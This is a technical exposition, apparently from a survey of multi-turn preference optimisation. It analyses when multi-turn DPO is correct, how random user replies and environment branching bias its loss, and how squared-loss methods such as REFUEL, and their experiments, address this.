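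**A different system prompt** changes the input, and it often changes the function too, because raters may apply a different standard to a model with different instructions. But the prompt that matters is the one under which the loss computes the probabilities. The identity holds for any complete trajectory, whoever generated it, so a developer can use a special instruction to get a better continuation and then remove the instruction before training. Liu and colleagues do something similar with reinforcement learning. Their model reads the test results of failed attempts and writes a new first turn for the branch, and they then remove the review material from the training input. In a DPO pair built this way, both continuations would have the same visible history.

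### Files and databases

Suppose an agent's first continuation deletes a customer's record, and the second continuation then starts from the same transcript. The model reads the same input, but a lookup that would have succeeded now fails. The environment responds differently, so V is no longer the same function. Liu and colleagues therefore define a coding agent's state as the environment together with the context the agent retains. They point out that methods that branch only the conversation leave the two inconsistent.

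*Returning to Development States* (2026) shows how much this can matter, using one task chosen because it depended on a database. Agents that restarted with the saved code changes but without the database solved it in none of five runs. With a snapshot of the whole machine, they solved it in four of five. If success earns 1 and β is 0.1, a success rate of 80% under the reference policy gives a soft value of 0.98, while a rate of zero gives 0. Five failures are also consistent with a success rate of 1%, which would give a soft value of 0.54, but the leftover would still be 0.44. In the same experiments, saving the changed files was often enough when all of a task's progress was in the code repository.

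Restoring only some of the environment can introduce errors. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) gives the example of a Python program connected to a database. If a developer branches only the program, one branch's database updates leak into the others. If only the database is branched, the program keeps outdated information about it. Replaying the earlier tool calls is not a safe substitute, because timing, background activity and remote responses can change the results (*BunshinRL*, 2026). Liu and colleagues avoid most of these problems by running each attempt in its own virtual machine and saving the disk after every turn. They also forbid background processes so that everything that persists between turns is on the disk.

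None of this reverses effects outside the machine. *DeltaBox* (2026), another system for restoring agents' environments, cannot roll back a write to a remote database without help from the remote service, such as a transaction that the service can cancel. So if an agent's first continuation charges a real credit card, the second starts from a different state, with the charge already made.

A matching environment isn't enough either. Baisero and Amato prove that when an agent acts on its history, the value of an environment state alone is generally not well defined. In one of their test problems, an agent has to leave a building by the correct exit, which it can identify only from the color of a beacon. An agent that has seen the beacon and one that hasn't may stand in the same spot but have very different chances of leaving by the correct exit. Likewise, two agents with identical files but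 different transcripts are in different states.

### A simulated user with a hidden persona

A simulated user often has a persona or goal, z, that the model can't see. The model reads only the conversation, so its log-ratios involve V(s), the value given the visible history s. V(s,z) is the penalized return that the same policy obtains on average when the hidden information is z, and V(s) is the average of V(s,z) over the values of z that fit the conversation so far. Baisero and Amato use the same distinction. V(s) cancels if the visible histories match, but V(s,z) cancels only if z is the same too.

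For example, suppose the user may be patient or impatient with equal probability, and the conversation so far gives no clue. The model can send reply a or reply b, after which the conversation ends with these rewards:

| User | Reward after a | Reward after b | V(s,z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 3 | 2 | 2.62 |
| Impatient | 1 | 0 | 0.62 |
| Average | 2 | 1 | 1.62 |

Here β is 1 and the reference policy gives each reply probability 1/2. Under the optimal policy, the log-ratio of a is 1 higher than that of b, so DPO predicts that raters will prefer a to b 73% of the time.

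If the simulator keeps the same persona in both branches, the rewards always differ by 1 and the prediction is correct. If it draws a new persona for each branch, half the pairs compare a patient user with an impatient one. In those pairs the rewards differ by 3 or −1, which is the true gap of 1 plus or minus the difference of 2 in V(s,z). The average gap is still 1, but raters prefer reply a only 67% of the time. A model fitted to this rate will estimate the gap between the replies as 0.71, so its preference for reply a will be too weak.

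Fixing the persona within a pair removes only what it contributes equally to both sides. If impatient users preferred b, pairs with an impatient user would contradict pairs with a patient one. The model could not fit both unless the conversation indicated which type of user it had.

In *Playpen*, both dialogues in a whole-dialogue pair come from the same game instance, so they share the same hidden information. This matters in Wordle, where the player's opening prompt can be the same for different secret words. If Horst and colleagues had paired games with different words, the visible starting states would have matched, but one game might have been preferred only because its word was easier. *PB-GRPO* also keeps the persona and the hidden preference fixed throughout a dialogue, although the opening messages change between epochs.

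A persona can also change unintentionally. In *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization*, the client model samples its responses independently in each branch. If a client model's instructions specify who the client is, only the reply differs between branches, but otherwise the model may portray a busy parent in one and a reluctant retiree in the other, both consistent with the conversation so far.

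The problem is worse if the simulator draws the new persona independently of the earlier conversation. A user who has complained for three turns may then suddenly become easy to please. The replies no longer follow the distribution that defines V(s), so the innovations need not average to zero.

### Continuations that stop before the end

So far, both continuations have run to the end of the conversation. Suppose instead that the preferred one stops at state s⁺ and the rejected one at s⁻, and that more turns could follow. If raters judge only the rewards earned in the two segments, the value at the branch point still cancels, but V(s⁺) − V(s⁻) remains. The two segments cannot end in the same state, because each history records what the model did after the branch. Their values could be equal only by coincidence or because the segments leave equally good prospects.

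In the program-repair example, where turn one either runs the failing test (A) or opens the source file (B), the log-ratios of A and B differ by 0.434. But developers often label a segment by how the conversation later turned out, and the leftover then depends on who continued the conversation. The 0.434 difference stays the same throughout the following table.

| What the label compares | Gap between A and B | Left over |
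|---|---|---|
| Reward in turn one | 0 | −0.434 |
| Average final reward if the reference policy continues | 0 | −0.434 |
| Average final reward if the optimal policy continues | 0.762 | 0.328 |
| The same, minus the optimal policy's later penalty | 0.434 | 0 |
| One finished conversation, with the better repair after A | 1 | 0.566 |
| One finished conversation, with the worse repair after A | −1 | −1.434 |

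Only the fourth label is exactly right. It is based on comparing the soft Q-values, 1.434 for A and 1 for B, which include both the later reward and the penalty the model incurs to obtain it. Rafailov and colleagues make the same correction when they analyze a search that looks only a few steps ahead, adding the optimal value at the last state to the rewards so far.

Many developers use something closer to the second or third label. Xiong and colleagues describe a common method in mathematics, which scores each step by generating several completions from it and counting how many reach the right answer. They point out that this estimates an unpenalized Q-value. Some of the methods they review use these estimates to choose between next steps from the same prefix, then apply ordinary DPO to those steps. The shared prefix removes V at the branch point from these comparisons, but the label still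 measures a different quantity from the one the log-ratios represent.

The last two rows have a simpler remedy, which is to include the later turns in both sums. The developer already has the finished conversations, and the leftover is just the log-ratio of the repair that the loss omits, so including those turns accounts for it exactly, provided the transitions are deterministic. This remedy is not available to developers who want to train only on a selected stretch of conversation, as *SDPO* does.

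A turn limit does not count as a cut if the task itself ends there and nothing later can earn a reward. In a task that ends after eight turns, for example, V is zero at the limit and the identity holds. The number of turns left is then part of the state, so a continuation that branches after turn three must have five turns left. If the software resets the counter to eight, the new continuation starts with a different V from the continuation it is meant to match.

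## What random replies after the branch leave behind

The DPO loss can leave out the effect of random user replies, even when two continuations start from the same state and both run to the end of the conversation. A random reply can make the conversation turn out better or worse than expected. Raters who compare finished conversations respond to that luck, but the log-ratios do not contain it.

### Where the extra term comes from

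The derivation for deterministic transitions changes in one place. If several states could follow a turn, its soft Q-value contains the average of V over them:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + E[V(s′)],

where E weights each possible next state by its probability. The optimal policy depends on Q as before, so the log-ratio of a turn is still ℓ = Q(s,a) − V(s). Solving for the rewards in a conversation of three turns gives

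r(s₁,a₁) = ℓ₁ + V(s₁) − E[V(s₂)]

r(s₂,a₂) = ℓ₂ + V(s₂) − E[V(s₃)]

r(s₃,a₃) = ℓ₃ + V(s₃)

The first line now contains an average over the states that the user's reply could have produced, and the second contains the value of the state that it did produce. These two no longer cancel. Adding the lines gives

total reward = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + ℓ₃) + V(s₁) + (V(s₂) − E[V(s₂)]) + (V(s₃) − E[V(s₃)]).

Xiong and colleagues label the three parts of the total reward A (the sum of the log-ratios), B (the starting value) and C (the sum of the value innovations). When two conversations share a start, B cancels, and the difference in total reward is the difference in A plus the difference in C. The DPO loss includes only the difference in A.

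The same decomposition exists in ordinary reinforcement learning, without the penalty for departing from a reference policy. Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, split a trajectory's return into three parts, which are the average return from the starting state, the effect of the agent's actions, and the effect of factors outside the agent's control. They derive the third part by treating the environment as a second player, "nature", whose moves are the random transitions. An innovation is then the advantage of nature's move, just as a log-ratio is the advantage of the model's move. In their opening example, two people make equally good decisions in buying lottery tickets, but only one wins, so a comparison of outcomes would favor the winner's choice of numbers.

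*RTPO* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning method for agents that take many turns. It makes a related point about judging one turn by the result of a whole run, which also depends on the state the turn started from and the randomness that came after it. Branching from a shared state controls for the starting state but not for the later randomness.

### Two cancellations that are easy to confuse

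The probability of a trajectory under a policy π is a product of two kinds of factors,

π(a₁|s₁) · P(o₁|s₁,a₁) · π(a₂|s₂) · P(o₂|s₂,a₂) · …,

where P is the probability that the user or tool responds with a given observation. Dividing by the probability of the same trajectory under the reference policy removes every P, since the user responds to a given message in the same way whichever policy wrote it. Only the model's turns remain, however random the replies are.

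This cancellation occurs when two policies are compared on one trajectory. Innovations involve the values of states on two different trajectories, and those need not be equal. The two facts are easy to confuse because they lead to the same formula. Xiong and colleagues note that putting whole-trajectory probabilities into the single-exchange DPO loss produces the same multi-turn loss as the telescoping derivation. C does not appear in the first derivation, so a developer who uses it gets no warning that the loss is correct only when C is zero.

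The cancellation of P justifies masking the observation tokens. A language model also assigns probabilities to the user's text, but these are predictions that change with training, so the trained model's prediction of a reply does not cancel against the reference model's. Without a mask, the loss would train the model to predict users and tools as well as to respond to them. Zhang likewise excludes tool output from the policy's likelihood.

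Masking is correct for both random and deterministic observations, but it does not remove innovations, because they enter through the preference labels. If a user happens to agree to a proposal and the conversation then scores well, the rater prefers that conversation whether or not the user's words count towards the loss.

### How large the leftover can be

Xiong and colleagues give a bound on C. With probability at least 0.9,

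|C| ≤ 4 · (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)^½,

where σ₁² is the variance of the innovation after the first turn, and so on. Each innovation averages to zero whatever happened earlier in the conversation, so innovations at different turns are uncorrelated and their variances add up. By Chebyshev's inequality, a quantity with mean zero is more than four standard deviations from zero at most one time in 16. The bound therefore holds about 94% of the time, provided each variance is an average over the possible histories.

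The standard deviation of C grows with the square root of the number of random replies. Suppose a conversation has five random replies, and each shifts V with a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard deviation is then 1.12 for C and 1.58 for the difference between two independent branches. A reward gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% preference, so random variation of this size can easily outweigh a real difference between two replies.

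Differences between random replies matter only if they change the value. A user may write "thanks" or "thank you", and a tool may print a different timestamp on every call, without changing what the model can achieve afterwards. In such cases the observation is random, but the innovation is zero or close to it.

For code execution, Xiong and colleagues set C to zero because the history, including the program the model has just written, determines the output. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also treats mathematics with symbolic checkers and code run on deterministic tests as deterministic environments. It describes them as covering most practical uses of automatically checkable rewards. Exceptions include programs that draw random numbers or that time out only when the machine is busy.

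User replies are random, and a live search engine may return different pages for the same query. Services can also change over time, which is why *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds* excludes live tool interfaces. If a service changes between the two branches, the effect is the same as when the first branch alters a database, and even B may not cancel.

Reusing a simulated user's random numbers in both branches does not solve the problem. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* describes random tool responses as deterministic functions of the history and hidden noise, and a developer could give both branches the same noise. But the model does not observe the noise, so V is still an average over it, and the innovations remain. If the developer kept one draw of the noise for all of training, the environment would be deterministic, as DPO assumes.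 The model would then learn to exploit that one draw, which is little evidence of how real users reply.

### Multi-turn DPO where the leftover is zero

Xiong and colleagues tested the loss in 2024 on mathematics problems with a Python interpreter, where C is zero. They call it multi-turn DPO, or M-DPO, and they mask the interpreter's output. (Their paper subtracts the preferred side's sum of log-ratios from the rejected side's, evidently by mistake, since minimizing that version would favor the rejected trajectory.)

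They first fine-tuned four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 510,000 worked solutions that used Python. They then ran three rounds of M-DPO, each on a different third of 60,000 problems. In every round, they collected 30 attempts of up to six turns at each problem, 20 from the current model and 10 from the previous round's. They sorted the attempts by whether the final answer was correct, discarded those that reached the right answer despite an error in the code, and paired a random correct attempt with a random incorrect one. This gave 15,000 to 20,000 pairs per round. After each round, the new model became the reference policy for the next.

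The table below gives the percentage of problems solved on two test sets, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (harder problems from algebra, geometry and other fields). "Unmasked DPO" treats the entire transcript, including the interpreter's output, as a single answer.

| Model | Fine-tuned only, GSM8K / MATH | Unmasked DPO, GSM8K / MATH | M-DPO, GSM8K / MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1.1 7B | 77.5 / 46.1 | 81.7 / 48.9 | 83.9 / 51.2 |
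| CodeGemma-1.1 7B | 77.3 / 46.4 | 79.1 / 48.9 | 81.5 / 50.1 |
| Mistral v0.3 7B | 77.8 / 42.7 | 79.8 / 45.1 | 82.3 / 47.5 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 84.1 / 51.0 | 85.2 / 53.1 | 86.3 / 54.5 |

These are small models from 2024, so the differences between scores matter more than the scores themselves. Masking improved every result by 1.1 to 2.5 points. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to the harm of learning to predict tool output, especially the long, abnormal messages that badly written code produces. A multi-turn version of KTO, which learns from single attempts instead of pairs, came within two points of M-DPO on every test.

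They also varied the training of Gemma-1.1:

| Setting | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| M-DPO as above, β = 0.1 | 83.9 | 51.2 |
| Original reference policy in all rounds | 79.9 | 48.0 |
| β = 0.01 | 81.7 | 50.1 |
| β = 0.5 | 82.8 | 49.7 |
| Attempts from the current model only | 83.1 | 49.5 |
| 12 attempts per problem | 83.5 | 51.2 |
| 6 attempts per problem | 82.0 | 49.2 |
| Extra term for the likelihood of correct attempts | 81.7 | 49.5 |

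Updating the reference policy mattered most. A fixed reference penalizes the model for all the distance it has moved since the start, while an updated one penalizes only the distance moved since the last update. Xiong and colleagues suspect that the weaker penalty helps here because checking a final answer gives a more accurate reward than those available for general chat. The cancellation holds either way because it requires only that both sides of a pair have the same reference policy. Varied attempts also helped. A very small β produced the largest gain in the first round but made later attempts too similar for the model to learn much from them.

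M-DPO mainly made correct solutions more frequent. With more than 16 attempts per problem, the M-DPO models solved about as many problems as the fine-tuned models they started from.

The experiments support both the loss and the mask in a deterministic setting, but they include no random observations, so they cannot show how much harm innovations do. Xiong and colleagues prove a guarantee for random transitions, but for a different algorithm, which estimates the transition probabilities explicitly and plans with them. They say that M-DPO is biased for conversations with random replies, and they leave the remedy, estimating C and subtracting it as a margin, to future work.

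### A risky reply that is no better on average

Suppose a user asks for help with a slow program, and the model can send one of two replies. The safe reply is a small fix that always scores 1. The risky reply proposes a redesign, which the user agrees to 25% of the time. The conversation scores 4 if the user agrees and 0 otherwise. Let β be 1, and let the reference policy choose each reply with probability 0.5.

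The model has nothing left to decide once the user has responded, so the soft value of the resulting state is just the score. Both replies have a Q-value of 1, since 0.25 · 4 = 1. The optimal policy therefore leaves their probabilities at 0.5, all log-ratios are zero and V at the branch point is 1. The innovations account for everything else:

| Conversation | Score | Log-ratio | V at the branch point | Innovation |
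|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe reply | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Risky reply, user agrees | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Risky reply, user declines | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

A developer now runs each reply once from the same branch point and asks raters to compare the finished conversations. The raters follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. If the user agreed to the redesign, the risky side is ahead by 3 and wins 95% of the time. If the user declined, it is behind by 1 and wins 27% of the time. Overall, it wins

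0.25 · 0.953 + 0.75 · 0.269 = 0.44

of the comparisons. With β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, the DPO formula for the chance that the risky side wins is simply the probability that the policy gives the risky reply. Training therefore sets that probability to 0.44. More data will not help, since 0.44 is the result with unlimited comparisons.

The innovations average to zero, because 0.25 · 3 − 0.75 · 1 = 0. But the logistic function flattens for large gaps, so a lead of 3 raises the win rate by much less than three times the amount that a deficit of 1 lowers it. A squared-error loss, such as that of Gao and colleagues, would average the innovations without this distortion. Raters who judged each reply by its prospects instead of its result, as regret-based preference models assume, would be indifferent between the two.

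*Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) uses the identity that a policy's shortfall on the penalized objective equals β times the KL divergence from its trajectory distribution to the optimal policy's. If the error makes a probability 0.44 instead of 0.5, this divergence is only 0.007.

The error is larger at the smaller values of β that developers use. The raters' choices imply a reward gap of −0.24 between the replies, and DPO divides that gap by β to get the difference in log-probabilities. At β = 0.1, the best value in Xiong and colleagues' experiments, DPO gives the risky reply a probability of 0.08, while the optimal probability is still 0.5. The shortfall rises to 0.04.

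Rare disasters are a more serious case. A reply that scores 2 in 99% of conversations and −1,000 in the rest has an average score of about −8, so at β = 1 the optimal policy chooses it over the safe reply with a probability of about 0.0001. But DPO gives it a probability of 0.72, because it wins 73% of the comparisons in which nothing goes wrong, and each disaster counts as only one lost comparison, however bad it is.

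Xiong and colleagues slightly overstate the problem when they write that with random observations the loss "cannot lead to the optimal policy". The errors vanish if, for example, the two replies have the same distribution of scores, though a developer cannot usually count on this. The direction of the error depends on how the random outcomes are distributed. In the first example DPO undervalues a reply with a rare large gain, and in the second it overvalues a reply with a rare large loss.

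### Selecting lucky rollouts

Developers often generate several continuations of a reply and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose someone does this with five continuations of the risky reply. The user agrees in at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.75⁵ = 0.76, so users seem to agree about three times as often in the selected data as their true rate of 25%. If raters then compare the selected rollout with the safe reply, DPO raises the probability of the risky reply to 0.79.

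Other ways of building pairs from the same branch point give very different results, again for β = 1:

| How the developer forms pairs | Probability of the risky reply | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| One rollout of each reply, Bradley-Terry raters | 0.44 | 0.007 |
| One rollout of each reply, the higher score always wins | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Best of five risky rollouts against the safe reply, Bradley-Terry raters | 0.79 | 0.18 |
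| Average score of five risky rollouts against the safe reply, Bradley-Terry choices | 0.50 | below 0.001 |
| Best against worst of five rollouts from the reference policy, the higher score always wins | 0.12 | 0.33 |

The third and fourth rows use the same five rollouts. Averaging the rollouts nearly removes the error, while keeping only the best one makes it far worse.

The last row resembles a common practice in training chat models, which Xiong and colleagues list among ways to collect varied data. Selection works against the risky reply here because, among five mixed rollouts, a failed redesign is often the worst and a successful one is less often the best. In 42% of such groups, the best and worst rollouts both begin with the risky reply and differ only in how the user responded, so the log-ratios of that reply cancel. If the model took further turns, only their log-ratios would remain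 in the loss, and training would lower the probability of whatever the model wrote after the user declined, even if it was the best possible answer.

Selecting data by outcome is much less harmful when transitions are deterministic, because the telescoping identity then holds for every trajectory. Zhang shows for a related regression loss that selecting responses by outcome does not change the policy at which the loss is zero, provided that the normalizer is exact, the data still cover every response and the model can represent the target. With random replies, the identity without C holds only on average, and selection changes that average. Zhang therefore requires any data selection to preserve the transition probabilities when learning soft values from random transitions.

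Methods that imitate successful trajectories have a similar weakness. Decision Transformer, for example, learns to predict the next action from the current state and a desired return. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) describes a simple gambling problem on which such methods fail even with infinite data, because a trajectory can reach a high return by chance. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) qualifies this criticism and traces the failures to a mismatch between the criterion for success and the objective. In the example, the objective is the average score, but imitating only the conversations that scored 4 would teach the model always to send the risky reply, because the safe one cannot score 4.

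When the score can only be 1 or 0, the criterion and the objective are the same, and selection does less damage. Suppose two replies succeed at rates p and q, and a developer pairs a random success with a random failure, as Xiong and colleagues did. Among pairs that contain both replies, the first one wins with odds of p(1−q) to q(1−p). DPO then fits a gap of

log( p/(1−p) ) − log( q/(1−q) ),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than q. So it ranks the replies correctly, but the gap is a difference in log-odds instead of a difference in average reward. Success rates of 60% and 40% give a gap of 0.81 where the true one is 0.2, and rates of 99% and 98% give 0.70 where the true one is 0.01. Training would make the model far too confident in the second case, though at least in the better reply.

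### Treating the whole conversation as one action

Treating the entire trajectory as one long action, instead of dividing the conversation into turns, gives a single normalizer, Z(prompt), and no innovations. This treatment is correct when transitions are deterministic, as in the program-repair example.

With random replies, Z(prompt) still cancels, but the target changes. The derivation now maximizes over all probability distributions on trajectories, and the solution multiplies the reference probability of each trajectory by exp(total reward / β) before normalizing. In the example this gives:

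| Conversation | Score | Reference probability | Target probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe reply | 1 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Risky reply, user agrees | 4 | 0.125 | 0.80 |
| Risky reply, user declines | 0 | 0.375 | 0.04 |

The target assigns the risky reply a probability of 0.84. In the target, users also agree to the redesign 95% of the time, but real users agree only 25% of the time. No policy can produce that 95% rate, because the model chooses only its own words. More persuasive wording might raise the rate of agreement, but that would be a different reply with its own probabilities. If the model sends the risky reply to real users 84% of the time, its average score stays at 1 and it incurs a penalty of 0.26.

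Zhang makes this objection in an appendix to his October 2026 revision. He points out that the observation probabilities cancel from the ratio of the two policies, but that this does not make the target feasible, since reweighting whole trajectories can change the probabilities of observations that the policy does not control. His counterexample has a single available action, followed by a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability. Every policy is the same, so the best attainable value is 0.5. The trajectory-level formula instead gives

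β log( (1 + exp(1/β)) / 2 ),

which is 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.93 at β = 0.1. The excess comes entirely from pretending that the model can influence a coin toss.

This problem was known well before DPO. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, derives policies by asking which actions are probable given that a trajectory is a good one. If transitions are random, the answer also contains transitions that are more favorable than the real ones. In the notation used here, and in the form that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives, the Q-value becomes

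Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β log E[exp(V(s′)/β)],

in place of r(s,a) + E[V(s′)]. The exponential gives most of the weight to the best outcomes. For the risky reply, this Q-value is 2.67 instead of 1. The reply with the rare disaster gets 1.99, although its true average is about −8, and the trajectory-level target would send it 73% of the time. Levine describes the error as an assumption that the agent can control its environment at a price, so that it plans as if it could remove unlikely but extremely bad results of its actions.

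Masked DPO does not reach this target. The target requires different log-ratios for the conversation where the user agreed and the one where the user declined, but the model's turn, and therefore its log-ratio, is the same in both. No policy can reproduce the comparisons exactly, and the probability of 0.44 is the best fit to them.

Unmasked DPO, which includes the user's tokens in the loss, can fit the preferences perfectly by making the model overestimate how often users agree. Suppose the reference model correctly predicts that users agree 25% of the time, and Bradley-Terry raters compare all three kinds of conversations. The loss is then lowest when the model sends the risky reply with probability 0.84 and predicts agreement with probability 0.95.

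Levine removes the error by holding the transition probabilities fixed and optimizing only the policy. The Q-value then uses the plain average E[V(s′)] again, and the value innovations return.

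## Losses that stay correct when replies are random

Value innovations enter the multi-turn loss when it compares the outcomes of whole continuations. But the log-ratio ℓ(a) of a single turn is still Q(s,a) − V(s) when replies are random, so two turns a and b from the same branch point s satisfy

Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) = ℓ(a) − ℓ(b).

V(s) = β log Z(s) cancels exactly, and no innovation terms appear because Q already averages over the replies. A loss therefore stays correct with random replies if it includes only the log-ratios of the first turns after the branch point and fits them to a difference in expected values.

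A developer cannot observe an expected value, because running a conversation to its end and scoring it gives only one random outcome.

### How REFUEL works

Gao and colleagues built a training method, REFUEL, around this identity in 2024. It needs a reward model that scores whole conversations. Each iteration starts from the current policy π_t and has five steps:

1. Roll in: π_t talks to a simulated user up to a randomly chosen turn. The history at that point is the branch point s.
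2. Reset: the developer feeds this history back into the model and samples two turns from π_t, a and b.
3. Roll out: π_t and the simulated user continue each branch independently to the end.
4. Score: the reward model gives the finished conversations scores R_a and R_b.
5. Regress: training minimizes the average of

( β log( π(a|s) / π_t(a|s) ) − β log( π(b|s) / π_t(b|s) ) − (R_a − R_b) )².

The next iteration collects new conversations with the resulting policy, π_{t+1}. In the implementation, one complete conversation supplies both the prefix and the first continuation, so only the second continuation requires a restart. Branching at one random turn per conversation, instead of at every turn, saves computation.

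The later turns of each branch affect the scores, but their log-ratios do not appear in the loss. Other conversations, in which the random branch point falls later, train the model on later turns.

### Averages of rewards and averages of labels

Write x for the difference in log-ratios and D for the difference in scores. For any branch point and pair of turns, the average squared loss over possible outcomes is

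E[(x − D)²] = (x − E[D])² + Var(D).

The variance does not depend on the policy being trained, so the loss is lowest at x = E[D], the true difference in expected scores. In the risky-reply example, D is 3 if the user agrees to the redesign (25% of the time) and −1 otherwise. The average loss is x² + 3, which is lowest at x = 0. At β = 1, this minimum gives the risky reply the correct probability of 0.50, whereas DPO gives it 0.44.

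The logistic loss also recovers an average, but it is an average of the labels. When Bradley-Terry raters compare single outcomes, the loss is lowest where σ(x) = E[σ(D)], whereas the correct x satisfies σ(x) = σ(E[D]).

Unlike DPO, the squared loss needs numerical scores and hence a separate reward model, but this extra step is useful when replies are random. Raters who compare finished conversations see how each one turned out, so a Bradley-Terry reward model can describe their choices correctly. Fitting the policy with the squared loss then averages the reward model's scores over the random outcomes. DPO combines the two steps and never takes that average.

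This works only if the scores have the right scale. A reward model that scored a successful redesign 3 instead of 4 would still rank all outcomes correctly, but the risky reply's average would fall from 1 to 0.75.

The squared loss can also need a lot of data. The reply that scores 2 in 99% of conversations and −1,000 in the rest averages 9.02 less than the safe reply. But the difference in a single pair has a standard deviation of about 100, so estimating the gap to within a standard error of 1 takes about 10,000 pairs. With 100 pairs, there is a 37% chance that the −1,000 score never appears, in which case the regression estimates that the dangerous reply is better by 1.

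### Why the later turns stay out of the loss

A squared loss that summed the log-ratios of all turns, as multi-turn DPO does, could still give the wrong policy. Suppose the model opens with a fixed greeting, the user is in a good or a bad mood with equal probability, and the model then sends one of two equally good closing messages. The conversation scores 4 if the user is in a good mood and 0 otherwise. With β = 1 and a reference policy that chooses each closing message half the time, the optimal policy is the reference policy, because the model's choice doesn't affect the score.

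Many pairs of conversations still differ by 4, and only the log-ratios of the closing messages can account for the difference. The average of these log-ratios over the reference policy's choices is at most zero, and it becomes negative if the trained policy favors one message. The loss therefore falls if the policy favors an arbitrary closing message for users in a bad mood. It is lowest, at 7.2 instead of 8, when that message has a probability of 0.95. REFUEL avoids this error because its loss omits the closing messages when a pair branches at the greeting.

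Zhang's sequence regression can keep all the turns because it corrects each log-ratio by adding β times the KL divergence, at the current state, from the policy that collected the data to the policy in training. The corrected log-ratio averages zero in every state, so it cannot fit the effect of a user's mood. He proves that random tool outputs then add only a term that, like Var(D) in REFUEL, does not depend on the trained policy. In the example, the loss is again lowest when both closing messages have a probability of 0.5.

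This method works on tokens, for which the KL divergence is a sum over one vocabulary. A sum over all possible turns would be as intractable as Z(s). The same correction also replaces each token's normalizer, so a single conversation is enough without a second branch. Zhang's paper is purely theoretical and leaves large-scale tests to future work.

Zhang also describes a statewise regression, which fits the log-ratio of an action at a stored history to that action's advantage. A free constant for each history replaces the normalizer. The actions may come from any policy that covers the available choices, but the continuations used to estimate the advantage must come from the policy in the denominator of the log-ratio. In REFUEL, therefore, a developer can't simply reuse rollouts from an earlier iteration, because those rollouts estimate how well the earlier policy would have continued.

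### A different Q-value from DPO's

REFUEL and DPO use the same cancellation but have different targets. The Q in DPO's derivation is the optimal soft Q-value, which assumes that the best penalized policy continues the conversation and subtracts its later penalties. REFUEL's rollouts instead estimate the average final score if π_t continues, without any penalty. An exact regression gives

π_{t+1}(a|s) = π_t(a|s) exp( Q_t(s,a)/β ) / Z(s),

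where Q_t is that average score.

The program-repair example shows the difference. Running the failing test (A) leads to repairs that score 2 and 0, while opening the source file (B) leads to two repairs that both score 1. With β = 1 and exact regressions, REFUEL would proceed as follows:

| Policy | Probability of A | Probability of the better repair after A | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
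| After one update | 0.50 | 0.88 | 1.38 |
| After two updates | 0.68 | 0.98 | 1.66 |
| After three updates | 0.85 | 0.998 | 1.84 |
| DPO's target with the initial model as reference | 0.61 | 0.88 | 1.46 |

The first update does not favor A, because the initial model would not take advantage of the better repair that A makes possible. Once the model learns to choose that repair, the next update makes A more likely. Further updates bring the average score close to the maximum of 2, because each one penalizes only the distance from the previous policy. A developer who wants the trained model to stay near the initial one has to stop early or add a penalty for distance from the initial model.

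DPO's own target is harder to reach when replies are random. Zhang shows that regression on exact soft Q-values would identify it, and he sketches how a second network could learn those Q-values. For each turn in the data, the training target for Q is the network's estimate of V at the state that actually followed. With V held fixed, this target is an unbiased estimate of the average V over possible next states.

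### The guarantee and its assumptions

Gao and colleagues prove that REFUEL can compete with any policy that its data cover, even with random replies. They compare it with a fixed policy π°, which need not be optimal, and make two assumptions:

- In every iteration, the fitted differences in log-ratios match the true differences in Q_t with an average squared error of at most ε, over the states and turns that π_t produces.
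- π° reaches no state more than C_s times as often as π_t does, and gives no turn more than C_y times the probability that π_t gives it. Both bounds hold in every iteration.

If the first policy is uniformly random and β is suitable, then after T iterations at least one of the policies has an average reward that falls short of π°'s by at most a constant times

H/√T + H · √( C_s · C_y · ε ),

where H is the number of turns. More iterations reduce the first term, and more accurate regression reduces the second.

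For language models, the bound is more useful as a check on the method's logic than as a prediction. The constant includes the square root of the logarithm of the number of possible turns, which is about 33 for 100-token turns and a 50,000-token vocabulary. C_s can also grow exponentially with the number of turns, because each state contains the full history. In practice, training starts from a capable model instead of a random one, and Gao and colleagues ran only two iterations in their main experiment.

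The pairing also makes the assumption about ε easier to satisfy. Earlier analyses of policy-gradient methods require the model's features to fit Q itself, or the advantage. REFUEL requires them to fit Q only up to an arbitrary function of the state, since that function is the same for both turns and cancels. For example, a request for a difficult proof may lower the value of every reply, but the model doesn't have to represent by how much. Gao and colleagues construct a problem in which this weaker condition holds exactly, although the best direct fit to Q has a squared error of 1.

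### What the 2024 experiments isolate

Gao and colleagues trained the open model Llama-3-8B-it on conversations of up to five turns. They took opening prompts from UltraInteract, a dataset of reasoning tasks, and had the larger Llama-3.1-70B-it simulate the user. GPT-4 compared each trained model's conversations with those of the original 8B model on 500 test prompts. The table shows win rates averaged over the five turns. REBEL is an earlier single-turn method with the same squared loss as REFUEL.

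| Training pairs | Logistic loss (DPO) | Squared loss (REBEL or REFUEL) |
|---|---|---|
| Last turn only, prefixes and answers from the dataset | 45.8 | 46.7 |
| Last turn only, prefixes from the dataset, new answers | 51.6 | 51.5 |
| Last turn only, prefixes and answers from the current policy | 53.7 | 54.2 |
| Any turn, prefixes from the dataset, new rollouts (MT-MIXED) | 52.7 | 54.2 |
| Any turn, prefixes and rollouts from the current policy (REFUEL) | not tested | 56.6 |

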